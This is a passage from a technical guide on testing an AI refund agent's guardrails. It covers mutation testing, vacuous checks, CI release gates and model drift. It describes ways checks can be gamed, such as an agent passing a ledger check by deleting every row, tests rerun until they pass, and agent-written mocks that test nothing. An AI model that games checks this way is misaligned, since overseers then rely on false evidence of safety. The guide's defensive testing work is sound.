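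A change in behaviour is not necessarily a regression. A new version that looks up the order before offering a refund takes an extra step but may make fewer mistakes. A new model will almost always change the fingerprint. In Bhardwaj's trials, Mistral-Large-3 used 561 tokens per trial and Llama-4-Maverick used 106, so switching between them would trigger an alarm even if the service improved. The amount of change also does not identify which answers got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several signals, including drift in the likelihood of the model's output, and found none that worked reliably across tasks and models.

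A changed fingerprint is a good reason to read some transcripts. If a behaviour matters, the shop should give it its own test, such as a limit on the cost per ticket. Huo and colleagues also recommend metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between runs instead of an exact output. For example, rewording a complaint without changing the facts should not change the refund amount.

### Retrying until the test passes

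Many teams set their test system to rerun a failed test and report success if any attempt passes, which gives pass@k. Suppose a model-based guardrail misses a certain forbidden email in 30% of trials. With up to three attempts, the test still reports success 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

This makes the result useless for a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case depends on the guardrail blocking the email every time, and the rerun discards the evidence that it doesn't. If the spy tool has recorded a forbidden email, the guardrail can let that email through, even if a later run passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results.

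Changing the agent slightly before each rerun doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate versions that were all harmful, tested each at a 5% error rate, and released any that passed. A harmful version got through in 97.5% of the simulations. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates cut this to 3.0%. A developer who rewords a prompt until the same live trials pass is running a similar search. Zhang and colleagues' procedure ends the attempt after a failure, and a repaired version needs new test data or a plan for repeated testing fixed in advance. The team can reuse the same scripted tests after every repair because chance plays no part in their results.

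Adding trials after a disappointing result is a milder form of the same mistake. Suppose a team plans 299 trials to support a miss rate below 1%, sees one miss, and extends the run to 473 because a test of that length allows one miss. If the true miss rate is 1%, the guardrail will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A team can legitimately repeat a trial if the model provider has an outage before the agent's first reply, since the trial has produced no result. The team should write this rule down before testing starts and log every repeat, because a guardrail that times out on difficult messages would also leave trials without a result.

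## Whether the tests would notice a broken guardrail

A test suite is adequate if it fails when the software is broken. A team can ask which test would fail if a developer deleted the guardrail by mistake, weakened its limit, or added a code path that bypasses it. Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted standard of adequacy, so teams rely on their own judgement about edge cases and acceptable failure rates. But a guardrail written in code is ordinary software, so its tests can be judged by two common measures, coverage and mutation score.

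### Why line coverage is not enough

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Here is a simplified version of the shop's upper limit, with two tests. The helpers are invented, and the spy returns a receipt:

```python
def dispatch(call, tool):
    if call.amount > 500:
        return "Refunds above $500 are not allowed."
    return tool(call)

def test_small_refund():
    assert dispatch(refund_call(40), SpyTool("refund")) is not None

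def test_large_refund():
    assert dispatch(refund_call(900), SpyTool("refund")) is not None
```

Together the tests run every line of `dispatch`, so coverage is 100%, but they check only that the function returned something. If a developer raises the limit from 500 to 5000, the $900 refund goes through and both tests still pass, though coverage falls because no test reaches the rejection any more. If the developer deletes the check altogether, both tests still pass and coverage stays at 100%, because the tests run the one line that remains.

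The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured it for ten popular open-source agents, focusing on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides whether to run it. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and killed 33.6% of the mutants. For 38.4% of the mutants, no test ran the faulty code, and for another 25.9%, tests ran it and still passed. Roughly 42% of the mutants that tests reached therefore survived.

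The best-tested agent, Kimi Code, had 93% line coverage in this part of the harness, but its tests detected only 71% of the mutants. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a 2026 survey, similarly reports that many tests written by language models ran the code but made assertions too weak to detect the planted faults.

### Vacuous checks

Bhardwaj and colleagues define two faults that let a check pass when it should fail. One is vacuity, where a check passes simply because the thing it checks is absent. For example, one of their automated tasks asks an agent to repair a ledger that doesn't balance. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize. An agent could therefore pass by deleting every row. The prompt told the agent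 not to delete rows, but nothing enforced this.

A test of the shop's audit log can have the same fault:

```python
def test_blocked_refunds_were_not_paid():
    log, paid = run_two_refunds(40, 900)
    for record in log:
        if record.verdict == "block":
            assert record.call not in paid
```

If somebody deletes the guardrail, the harness records no decisions, so the log is empty and the loop never runs. The test then passes even though the shop has paid out $900. The test would catch the deletion if it first asserted that the log contains a block for the $900 call.

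A vacuous test is harder to recognise when it collects all violations in a list and asserts that the list is empty. The assertion always runs, but it also passes if the log is empty. The line `assert refund.calls == []` in the $900 test has this form, so that test also checks that the scripted model used all its replies.

Bhardwaj and colleagues searched the 2,811 test functions in their own software and found 14 vacuous ones. Three were security tests that still passed after the team disabled tool registration. One of these checked that no tool accepted a file path, which is true when there are no tools. One author had written one of the 14 that same day, after spending hours fixing the same fault elsewhere. The scanner the team built for the search also missed the second form at first.

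Sometimes a check finds nothing to examine because its own search is too narrow. Another of their checks, which looks for invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a file of known law reporters, the series in which court decisions appear. The pattern didn't match citations to reporters missing from the file, so the check never examined them, and a document with an invented case passed. Invented citations are especially likely to name a reporter that isn't in the file.

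### Self-attested checks

A check is self-attested if it relies on a value supplied by the party it is checking. Suppose the shop's `send_email` tool takes both a recipient and the customer's address, and the model fills in both:

```python
def may_send(call):
    return call.recipient == call.customer_address
```

If the model confuses two tickets, it may enter the same stranger's address in both fields, and the guardrail allows the email. Requiring both values to be present would not prevent this. The guardrail has to read the customer's address from the ticket. In the test, the scripted model puts the same wrong address in both fields, and the spy must record no email.

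A test can be self-attested too. If a tester scripts the agent's final answer as "I could not issue that refund" and then asserts that the agent gave this answer, the test passes with or without a guardrail.

A stand-in that accepts too much has the same effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their installer with a fake Python interpreter that accepted every installation. Many real systems refuse that kind of installation, so the installer failed for users while its test kept passing. They rewrote the test to check where the installer tried to install the software, and five of the new test's seven cases failed on the old installer. In the shop's tests, a fake payment service should reject every request that the real one would reject.

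### 47 faults, then none, then 23%

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the checks in their own catalogue of 69 automated tasks, such as reconciling accounts and completing contracts. Their mutants are damaged copies of the work that a check inspects. The shop would instead damage the guardrail and see whether its tests fail, but the logic is the same, since a good check should reject every damaged copy. The mutants exposed 47 faults in checks that had passed review and were already in released software.

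The paper describes all 47 as vacuous checks, but its own breakdown doesn't quite fit:

| What the check did | Cases |
|---|---|
| accepted damaged work | 20 |
| still accepted damaged work after a partial repair | 14 |
| reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
| rejected good work | 2 |

Only the top two rows describe checks that passed too easily, and a check could appear in both. The third row describes a different problem. At one stage, 84 of 233 mutants received the verdict "could not run". The rate of wrong acceptances looked perfect because the calculation left out these mutants, which were the difficult cases.

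After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged copies. A program made 171 of these by applying each of three edits to the finished work from 57 tasks: emptying the file, filling it with blank space, and replacing its contents with filler text. AI agents wrote the other 38 after reading the purpose of each task but not the code of its check.

The paper gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of wrong acceptances. That limit treats the 209 copies as independent, but the three mechanical edits all destroy the whole file, so they are nearly the same edit. Counting 57 independent results instead of 171 would raise the limit for the mechanical mutants alone from 2.2% to about 6.3%. More importantly, Bhardwaj and colleagues had used the same kinds of mutant to find the faults they repaired, so a result of zero wrong acceptances was almost guaranteed.

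They then froze the checks and applied a new family of mutants, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content. A document kept its headings but lost the text beneath them, and a Python function kept its name but did nothing. The checks accepted 14 of these 60 mutants, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 35%.

Three of the 14 came from an incomplete repair. A check on operating instructions had accepted a document with all seven required headings and no text. The developers repaired that check but not three similar ones, for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing terms. The old mutants couldn't reveal this because they emptied the whole file, including the headings.

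Once a team has repaired its checks until they catch every mutant in a set, the set can still detect regressions but no longer measures how good the checks are. To measure that again, the team needs a different kind of mutant, since more of the old kind would add almost nothing, and it has to record the result before it repairs anything. Likewise, if the shop adds a guardrail test for each surviving mutant, it will eventually kill them all, but the 100% score will apply only to those mutants.

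It also helps if whoever writes the mutants hasn't read the tests. The 38 mutants written by AI agents exposed 16 faults that needed an understanding of the task, such as a contract clause that kept its heading but had text cancelling the obligation. At the shop, a colleague who knows the refund policy but not the test suite could write a few mutants of the guardrail.

### Six mutants of the refund guardrail

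Each mutant is a mistake a developer could plausibly make while changing the harness. The last column shows whether the basic $900 test, which uses one forbidden request and a spy, would be enough to catch it.

| Mutant | Test that should fail | Does the $900 test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the call to the guardrail | the $900 test | yes |
| Change `amount > 500` to `amount >= 500` | the $500.00 case, which expects a pause and, after approval, one refund | no |
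| Catch the guardrail's exception and continue as if it had returned "allow" | the test that a $40 refund fails closed when the guardrail crashes | no |
| Run the guardrail after the tool | the $900 test | yes |
| Skip the guardrail when the model repeats a call | the retry test, in which the model keeps requesting $900 | no |
| Leave out the audit event | the test that compares the log with the spy | no |

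At $500.00, the correct guardrail asks a human for approval and the mutant blocks the refund, so the spy records nothing at first in either case. To detect the mutant, the test must then approve the request and expect one refund. The $900 test detects the guardrail that runs too late only because it checks the spy.

The team can store each mutant as a patch, which is a file describing a change to the code, and name the test that should fail:

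```python
MUTANTS = {
    "delete_call.patch": "test_900_dollar_refund_never_reaches_the_tool",
    "swallow_exception.patch": "test_refund_fails_closed",
    "drop_audit_event.patch": "test_log_agrees_with_the_spy",
    # ... and the other three
}

@pytest.mark.parametrize("patch, test", MUTANTS.items())
def test_mutant_is_killed(patch, test, tmp_path):
    original = copy_project(tmp_path / "original")
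    mutant = copy_project(tmp_path / "mutant")
    apply_patch(mutant, patch)       # raises an error if it no longer fits
    assert run_test(original, test) == "passed"
    assert run_test(mutant, test) == "assertion failed"
```

The test must pass on the original, or its failure on the mutant means nothing. On the mutant, it must fail on an assertion, because a patch that breaks an import would make every test fail, whether or not it checks the guardrail. If a mutant removes a retry limit, the test may hang instead of failing. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend a fixed deadline for each mutant and record timeouts separately from passes and failures.

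Tools can generate more mutants automatically. Xiong and colleagues used mutmut for Python and StrykerJS for TypeScript. Such tools mostly make small edits, such as changing an operator or a constant, so the team will probably have to write by hand the mutants that reorder steps.

Some generated mutants behave exactly like the original. If amounts are whole numbers of cents, `amount > 50000` and `amount >= 50001` are the same rule, so no test can tell them apart. A person should identify these mutants by reading the code. If a team instead assumes that every mutant its tests failed to kill is equivalent and discards it, the score will always be perfect.

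### How developers test agents

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars.

| Kind of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests related to security or safety | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and similar trials | 78 (49.7%) |
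| Tests with prompt injection or other adversarial input | 8 (5.1%) |

The 60.5% from Dai and colleagues is the share of projects with at least one test for security, performance or similar demands. The 7–8%, which Huo and colleagues take from a study by Pan and others, is the share of all tests that address such demands. The two figures are compatible because a project with one safety test among a hundred counts toward the 60.5%, even though only 1% of its tests address safety. Most of the tests in the 7–8% concern security, so performance and recovery from failures receive even less attention.

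The counts by Dai and colleagues don't show whether the tests would detect a fault, but the study suggests where tests may be missing. In 152 of the projects, an agent could do similar things by several routes, such as editing a file directly or through a shell command. Of these, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, but a control on one route may not cover another. In 123 projects, an action that needs approval in interactive use might be reachable in another mode, such as an automatic one. Dai and colleagues present these as situations to review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. A team whose agent can issue refunds by several routes could write a mutant for each route that removes the guardrail from that route alone.

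Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 conditions in the code that depend on the model's output. Of these, 30 were policy guards, such as a rule on whether a tool may run. The existing tests exercised every outcome for 15 of the 30, which was the best result for any type of condition. The average was 26%. Testing both outcomes of a simple guard takes at least one passing case and one failing case, so half of these guards lacked one or both.

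A larger survey, *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered 39 frameworks and 439 applications and found that developers mostly test the predictable parts of an agent. Over 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows. Only about 1% of tests involved prompts, which Hasan and colleagues call a blind spot. Focusing on the predictable parts makes sense for a guardrail written in code, but a tool may have many tests that don't check its guardrail. For example, a test that calls the refund function directly bypasses the harness, so it would still pass if the guardrail were removed.

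All of these samples are open-source projects, and companies may test their private agents differently.

### Mocks written by coding agents

Coding agents now write many tests. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of coding agents' proposed changes that include tests rose from 31% to 52% over the period studied. The study did not evaluate the quality of the tests.

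Agents may use too many mocks, a common name for any test double. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* covers 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) made in 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

Part of this gap may come from differences between projects. In repositories with at least 50 commits by agents, the median shares were 36% and 28%, a small effect. In repositories with 10 to 49 such commits, they were 27% and 24%, a difference the study calls negligible.

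The study identifies mocks by words such as "mock", "spy" and "fake" in the code, and it does not measure whether the tests miss more faults. It would count the $900 test as adding mocks because of its `SpyTool`. For a guardrail, the number of mocks matters less than what they replace. This test replaces the guardrail itself:

```python
def test_large_refund_is_blocked(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(guardrail, "check", lambda call: "block")
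    assert guardrail.check(refund_call(900)) == "block"
```

A test that checks a verdict it supplied itself would pass on all six mutants. A less obvious version replaces the harness's dispatch function and asserts that the replacement received a "block".

Instructions to the coding agent may help limit mocking. The Browser Use project tells agents to use real objects in tests and to mock only the language model. The study found five commits by agents that added mocks in that project, and two of them seemed to break the rule. For guardrail tests, the rule also needs to allow mocks of tools that have external effects.

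### Whether mutants resemble real faults

A test suite that kills many mutants might still miss the faults that occur in practice, because developers don't make mistakes by changing one operator at random. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults may not fully represent real ones, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not show that their mutants resemble defects that arise in ordinary use.

Some of the six mutants match faults that people have encountered. OpenAI's Agents SDK let tools run even though a guardrail had tripped, which has the same effect as running the guardrail too late. A test that checked only a setting's value would have missed this fault. OpenAI's Guardrails library by default treats a guardrail's execution error as no violation, like the mutant that catches the exception. Bhardwaj and colleagues also used mutants to find faults in released software.

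Xiong and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They built a tool that generates tests for agent harnesses and compared it with general-purpose test generators. On average, it raised the mutation score by about 70% more than the best competing tool. They then collected 250 past bugs that the projects' own tests could not detect. The new tool's tests found 43, and the best competitor's found 2. The tool with the higher mutation score also found more real bugs, but the mutation score gave little idea of how many more it would find.

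In one project, OpenClaw, the two measures ranked a pair of tools differently. A competing tool killed 147 additional mutants and found 2 of 88 past bugs, while a simplified version of the new tool killed 141 and found 4. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, and the two experiments covered different parts of the code.

Mutation testing is weakest at finding missing code, because it works by changing code that exists. Xiong and colleagues found such a bug in Browser Use, which removes secrets from an agent's history before saving it. The code handled text, dictionaries and simple lists, but left a list inside another list unchanged, so a password there would be saved. Similarly, if the shop's guardrail has no rule for negative refunds, no mutant of its two limits will reveal the gap, and only a test case derived from the policy can.

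Some mutants also turn out not to be faulty. In the experiment with the new family of mutants, the checks accepted 21 of 67. Bhardwaj and colleagues read all 21 and found that 7 were not defective. One task, for example, requires that a test file contain no fixed waiting times. The mutant had emptied every function, which removed the waiting times too, so the check was right to accept it. Without this review, the developers would have tried to fix checks that already worked. Because the mutants changed only the work under inspection, they could not expose a self-attested check in the harness. Bhardwaj and colleagues found those by having two commercial AI agents review the code.

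A team's own past bugs make more realistic mutants. If the shop once fixed a guardrail that ignored earlier refunds on a ticket, it can undo that fix in a copy of the current code and run the tests. If the tests all pass, the shop could make the same mistake again without any test failing.

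## The release check in continuous integration

Continuous integration (CI) means running tests automatically on every proposed change to the software. A release check is a rule that turns the results into one of three decisions. "Release" lets the new version go out. "Hold" means the tests found a fault that somebody has to fix. "Investigate" means the results don't justify either decision, perhaps because some tests never ran, and a person has to find out why. The old version stays in use after a "hold" or an "investigate".

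The check also needs to be able to block a release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an advisory review can reject an action without preventing it. The shop can test this by proposing a change that deletes the guardrail and confirming that the CI system blocks the merge.

### Regression and capability suites

Anthropic separates two kinds of live trial. A regression suite tests whether the agent still handles everything it used to, and the agent should pass nearly 100% of it. A capability suite contains tasks the agent struggles with, so its pass rate should start low. For the shop, a broken $40 kettle is a regression case. A customer with three orders, one partly refunded, who wants to return half of another is a capability case. Only the regression suite belongs in the release check, because a low capability score is no reason to hold a release.

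When the agent handles a capability case reliably, the case can "graduate" to the regression suite. Anthropic gives no threshold. Ten successes in a row are weak evidence, because an agent that passes a case 85% of the time has a 20% chance of ten straight successes, and the case will then fail intermittently in the regression suite. At the same rate, the chance of thirty in a row is less than 1%. The team also has to keep adding harder capability cases, because a suite the agent always passes can't measure improvement.

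Cases shouldn't be moved out of the regression suite to get a release through. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) lets a team retire an obsolete case after a review, but never drop a failing one to make a build pass. Guardrail cases should go straight into the regression suite, because the guardrail has to reject a $900 refund from the first day.

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small suite can detect.

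### Stages, run time and cost

The shop can run its tests in four stages:

| Stage | When it runs | Live trials | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests and replays | every change | none | a few minutes | none |
| Small live set | the prompt, model, tool descriptions, policy or framework version changes | 30 cases, 4 trials each | 2 minutes | $5 |
| Large live set | every night | 200 cases, 5 trials each | 13 minutes | $44 |
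| Large live set, old version against new | before a release | 750 trials of each version | 19 minutes | $66 |

The costs assume that a ticket takes four model calls, each with 4,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so one trial costs

4 × (4,000 × $2 + 300 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.044

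The times assume six seconds per trial, with eight trials running at once. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) measured about six seconds for each added test of a marketing assistant. The largest suite in the paper, 133 tests run one after another, took about 13 minutes.

Prompt caching, which lowers the price of text the model has recently processed, could halve the bill. If 3,000 of the 4,000 input tokens are the same in every call and come from the cache at $0.10 per million, a trial costs about 2 cents. Anthropic also halves the price of requests sent in batches, but batching is a poor fit for an agent because each model call has to wait for the result of the previous one.

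Running the nightly set on Claude Haiku 5.5 would cut its cost from $44 to about $2, but the trials would then measure an agent that the shop doesn't run. Song warns against substituting a weaker model to save money, because models differ in how well they follow instructions.

Running 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $220 for the refund agent, but longer tasks cost far more. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 for one complex run on a frontier model, so the same 5,000 trials would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

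Song recommends putting 5–15% of all cases in the small live set. The set should include every safety case, every case for the rule being changed, every past failure the team has fixed, and a few ordinary requests.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tests, can run the first three stages from one file. The Python scripts are invented:

```yaml
name: release-check
on:
  pull_request:
  schedule:
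    - cron: '0 2 * * *'              # every night at 02:00 UTC
jobs:
  release-check:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 60
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
        with:
          fetch-depth: 0             # needed to list the changed files
      - run: pip install -r requirements.lock
      - run: pytest tests/exact --junitxml=results/exact.xml
      - run: python run_live.py --out results/live.json
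        env:
          LIVE_WHEN: prompts/ tools/ policy/ model.txt requirements.lock
          MODEL_API_KEY: ${{ secrets.MODEL_API_KEY }}
      - if: always()
        run: python release_check.py results/
```

If a scripted test fails, GitHub skips the live trials, so the shop doesn't pay for them. If the scripted tests pass, `run_live.py` runs the large set at night, and the small set when a proposed change touches anything listed in `LIVE_WHEN`. If it runs no trials, it records that none were necessary. Putting the live trials in a separate conditional job would be riskier, because GitHub reports a job as successful even when it skips the job because of its condition.

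Anthropic gives a fuller example for a coding agent at an insurer. A developer shortens the agent's instruction file and drops a line that forbids logging whole responses. In the next test run, the agent logs a response containing a customer's name and phone number. The insurer's policy script misses this because it looks only for fields marked as personal, and these details are in free text. Another check finds the response in the log, so the change can't merge.

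That example installs the newest version of Claude Code on every run, so a harness update could alter the results even if no one at the insurer changed a file. The shop's file installs the versions listed in `requirements.lock`, so a framework upgrade is a visible change and triggers the live trials.

### Results that block and results with a margin

An average score can hide a serious fault. In Song's example, a new version raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but does 4% worse on rules such as not leaking personal data. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) therefore uses hard blocks, conditions that prevent a release regardless of the average score. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) assigns each measure one of three modes (observe, review or block), but some findings, such as leaked personal data, block a release in any mode.

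| Result | Effect on the refund agent's release |
|---|---|
| One forbidden effect, such as a $900 refund | hold |
| One lost audit event | hold |
| One run over its retry or spending budget | hold |
| More false blocks than before | hold if the rise clearly exceeds 2 points |
| Fewer tickets resolved than before | hold if the fall clearly exceeds 5 points |
| Longer answers, or tools called in a new order | none, but the report shows the change |

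The margins are necessary because an agent that refers every refund request to a person would never cause a forbidden effect. Song therefore limits unnecessary refusals and referrals.

```python
BLOCKING = ["failed_exact_tests", "forbidden_effects",
            "lost_audit_events", "budget_overruns"]
MARGINS = {"fall_in_task_success": 0.05, "rise_in_false_blocks": 0.02}

def release_check(results, required_tests):
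    if any(results[name] != 0 for name in BLOCKING):
        return "hold"
    if not required_tests <= results["completed_tests"]:
        return "investigate"
    decision = "release"
    for name, margin in MARGINS.items():
        low, high = results[name]            # 95% interval
        if low > margin:
            return "hold"
        if not high <= margin:
            decision = "investigate"
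    return decision
```

`required_tests` is a set of test names that the team keeps in the repository. If any of those tests has no result, the function raises an error and the check blocks the release, so a run that finds no tests can't pass. The condition is `not high <= margin` rather than `high > margin` because the rate may be Python's "not a number" value if no trial finishes. Every size comparison with that value is false, so `high > margin` would let the release through.

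With 750 trials of each version and a 90% success rate, an unchanged agent meets the 5-point margin about nine times in ten. The small set's 120 trials are too few to rule out a 5-point fall, so when a change is proposed, the script should apply the blocking rules, hold the change if there is a clear fall, and leave the margins to the comparison before the release.

Published rules differ in how much failure they allow. Song requires safety rules to hold in every trial. Maiorano's rule promotes a build if at least 95% of safety tests pass and if three other scores and the response time meet their limits. It rolls a build back if any score is below 70% of its target, and otherwise holds it for human review. Some safety tests had failed in 34 of the 36 runs it promoted. Those failures may be borderline answers in a chat assistant, but a refund guardrail that stopped 96% of forbidden payments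 would let one in 25 through.

A guardrail that is itself a model will sometimes miss, so if a single miss blocked a release, a large test suite would block most releases. The team therefore needs a limit on misses for these guardrails, set before the trials start, and someone should still read each miss. The cap on refund amounts is enforced in code, so even one forbidden refund is a bug.

Maiorano's evaluation is a weak test of the rule. Over 38 runs, the rule rejected only the first two, in which half of the answers that needed a source had none, and it never returned a "hold". The published pseudocode also assumes that higher is better for every measure. If its thresholds include the response-time limit of 15,000 milliseconds, it would roll back a build that answers in 8,000 milliseconds and hold one that answers in 14,000. In that case, it would have promoted none of the 38 runs, which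 were all under the limit, so the software in the study must work differently. Testing the rule on one fast build that should pass would have exposed this mistake.

### Tests that did not run

Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, studied the automatic checks on an agent that builds interactive pages. When a page seemed unsafe to load, the system skipped the checks that needed a running page and recorded them as passes. This happened for 144 of 895 broken pages and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. The four samples behind these counts may overlap, but the pattern was the same in each. Because of the skips, those checks could catch at most about 84% of the broken pages.

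Each test's record needs to distinguish at least three outcomes: passed, failed and did not run. Xu found that only two of 13 checks clearly distinguished broken pages from acceptable ones, and that three others flagged at least 96% of the pages in each group. Before a check can block releases, the team should confirm that it flags bad versions and not good ones.

An inconclusive comparison should lead to an investigation. In that case, Bhardwaj's AgentAssay ends with exit code 2, which a CI system can display as a warning. If the pipeline continues after a warning, the release goes ahead without an investigation. Song counts an undecided safety verdict as a failure, but excludes undecided quality verdicts from the calculation and reports them separately.

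If the model provider has an outage, the scripted tests still run, but the live trials can't finish. The release has to wait, though the missing trials don't count as failures of the agent. Some harnesses switch to another model when the usual one is down, so each trial should record which model answered. Otherwise the check may use a different model's behaviour to approve a version.

**A quarantined test.** Quarantining a flaky test means letting releases proceed even if it fails, until somebody repairs it. The test should keep running, with a named owner and a deadline for the repair. Before quarantining a guardrail test, the team can run the mutants without it. If no other test fails when the guardrail is deleted, the release check can't detect a missing guardrail without this test, so the test has to stay in `required_tests`.

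### Who may override the check

Suppose the harness is paying some refunds twice. A developer has a fix that passes every scripted test, but the provider is down and the live trials can't run. Waiting would cost more than releasing, because the missing trials concern the model's behaviour, which the fix doesn't touch. Somebody should be able to override the "investigate" and put that decision on record:

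```json
{
  "kind": "release_override",
  "release": "2026-12-04.2",
  "decision": "investigate",
  "reason": "live trials did not run: model provider outage",
  "author": "developer-7",
  "approved_by": "payments-lead",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T12:00:00Z"
}
```

The person who approves an override must not be the author of the change, and a test can confirm that the system refuses an override approved by the author. If the live trials haven't passed by the time the override expires, the shop must go back to the old version. This is reliable only if the shop restores everything together, so Song's method uses a release manifest, which lists the exact prompt, model, tool definitions and policy released as one version.

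Allowing no override for a forbidden effect seems right, since the shop can always keep the old version. If the old version has the same fault, the shop can switch off the refund tool and let staff issue refunds by hand.

Teams also need to close two easier ways around the check. GitHub lets administrators bypass a required check unless the team turns that off. A developer can also loosen a margin or weaken a test in the same change that would otherwise have failed the check. In Anthropic's example, the tests come from the proposed change itself, so only a reviewer would notice. Song's rule is that software that improves prompts automatically may never change the criteria it has to meet, and the same rule makes sense for people. A change to the margins should be a separate proposal with its own reviewer.

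### Prompts with their safety rules removed

In the *LLM Readiness Harness* experiment with planted regressions, GPT-4.1 assigned support tickets to queues, and a policy check looked for violations such as asking a customer for a password. Each prompt ran on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets.

| Prompt | Support: policy score | Support: right queue | IT: policy score | IT: right queue |
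|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 28% | 0.93 | 38% |
| Altered to shift the choice of queue | 0.88 | 35% | 0.92 | 37% |
| Safety rules removed | 0.00 | 35% | 0.00 | 40% |

The prompt without safety rules sent slightly more tickets to the right queue, but its policy scores fell by 0.97 and 0.93, and the check rejected it. A check that measured only routing would have ranked the unsafe prompt higher, which is a good reason to measure policy separately.

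A fall from 97% to zero is obvious after two or three tickets, so the result does not show how small a fall the check can detect. The experiment also did not rerun the original prompt, so it did not measure false alarms. The middle row suggests that there would be some, because the check rejected that row's prompt on the IT tickets after a fall of about two tickets in 60. The score of zero on all 120 tickets is also odd, because a model without its safety rules is unlikely to break the policy every time. The policy check may have reacted to something mechanical, such as a change in the output format.

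The same study includes a more realistic test, an ordinary edit to the prompt. The second version replaced the queue definitions with guidance on when to escalate a ticket, and responses were faster. Across 600 tickets from each set, its policy score was about 8 points lower than the first version's. The paper discusses the effect on speed and routing but does not report a release decision for this edit.

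### Three regressions in Claude Code

Anthropic's own testing missed smaller faults in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse for some users:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Result of testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | slightly less intelligent, much faster |
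| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | no fault found |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | no regression found |

The evaluations did detect the loss from lower reasoning effort. Anthropic judged it worth the speed, and users disagreed. More trials would not have prevented that mistake, because the company was willing to accept too large a loss.

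The second change was meant to delete the agent's earlier reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, every later request also caused the model service to drop all but the newest block of reasoning, so the agent kept losing its record of why it had done things. Human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of those. Finding the cause took more than a week.

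A test with a scripted model would have been enough to catch this bug. The test moves a fake clock forward by 61 minutes, has the agent send three more requests, and checks that only the first contains the instruction for the service to delete old reasoning. A test that stopped after one request would have passed, because deleting the reasoning once was intended.

The third change was a prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of testing found no regression. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,900 trials of each version, so a small suite would probably miss a drop of that size too.

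Anthropic now runs a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it still tests the effect of individual lines. It will try changes that might make the agent less capable with a limited group for a while before releasing them gradually to users. More staff will also use the exact public version instead of the version for testing new features. The shop can easily apply the same idea by testing the package it deploys.

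### When the model changes and the code does not

The refund agent's behaviour can also change while the shop's code stays the same, because the model runs on the provider's servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that a provider can alter the model's weights, safety policies or serving software without changing the address that applications call. It cites a 2023 study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. Correct code wrapped in extra formatting would count as a failure on that measure, and it would also fail in an application that runs the code directly.

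The usual protection is to pin the version, which means requesting a model by a fixed version name instead of one that always points to the newest version. Pinning still relies on the provider to keep the model behind that name the same, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that outsiders rarely check this. The paper's method compares the probabilities that a service reports for each token. It can detect a change as small as one step of further training, but only some services report these probabilities. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one in use.

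Quality can fall even if the provider doesn't change the model. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse at times in August and early September 2025. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

For this reason, the nightly run should test the version customers are using as well as the newest code. If the production version's results fall overnight without a release, the cause is outside the shop's code. A guardrail that uses a hosted model can drift in the same way, so the nightly set needs passing and failing cases for the guardrail too.

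*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift, the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

D = P[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

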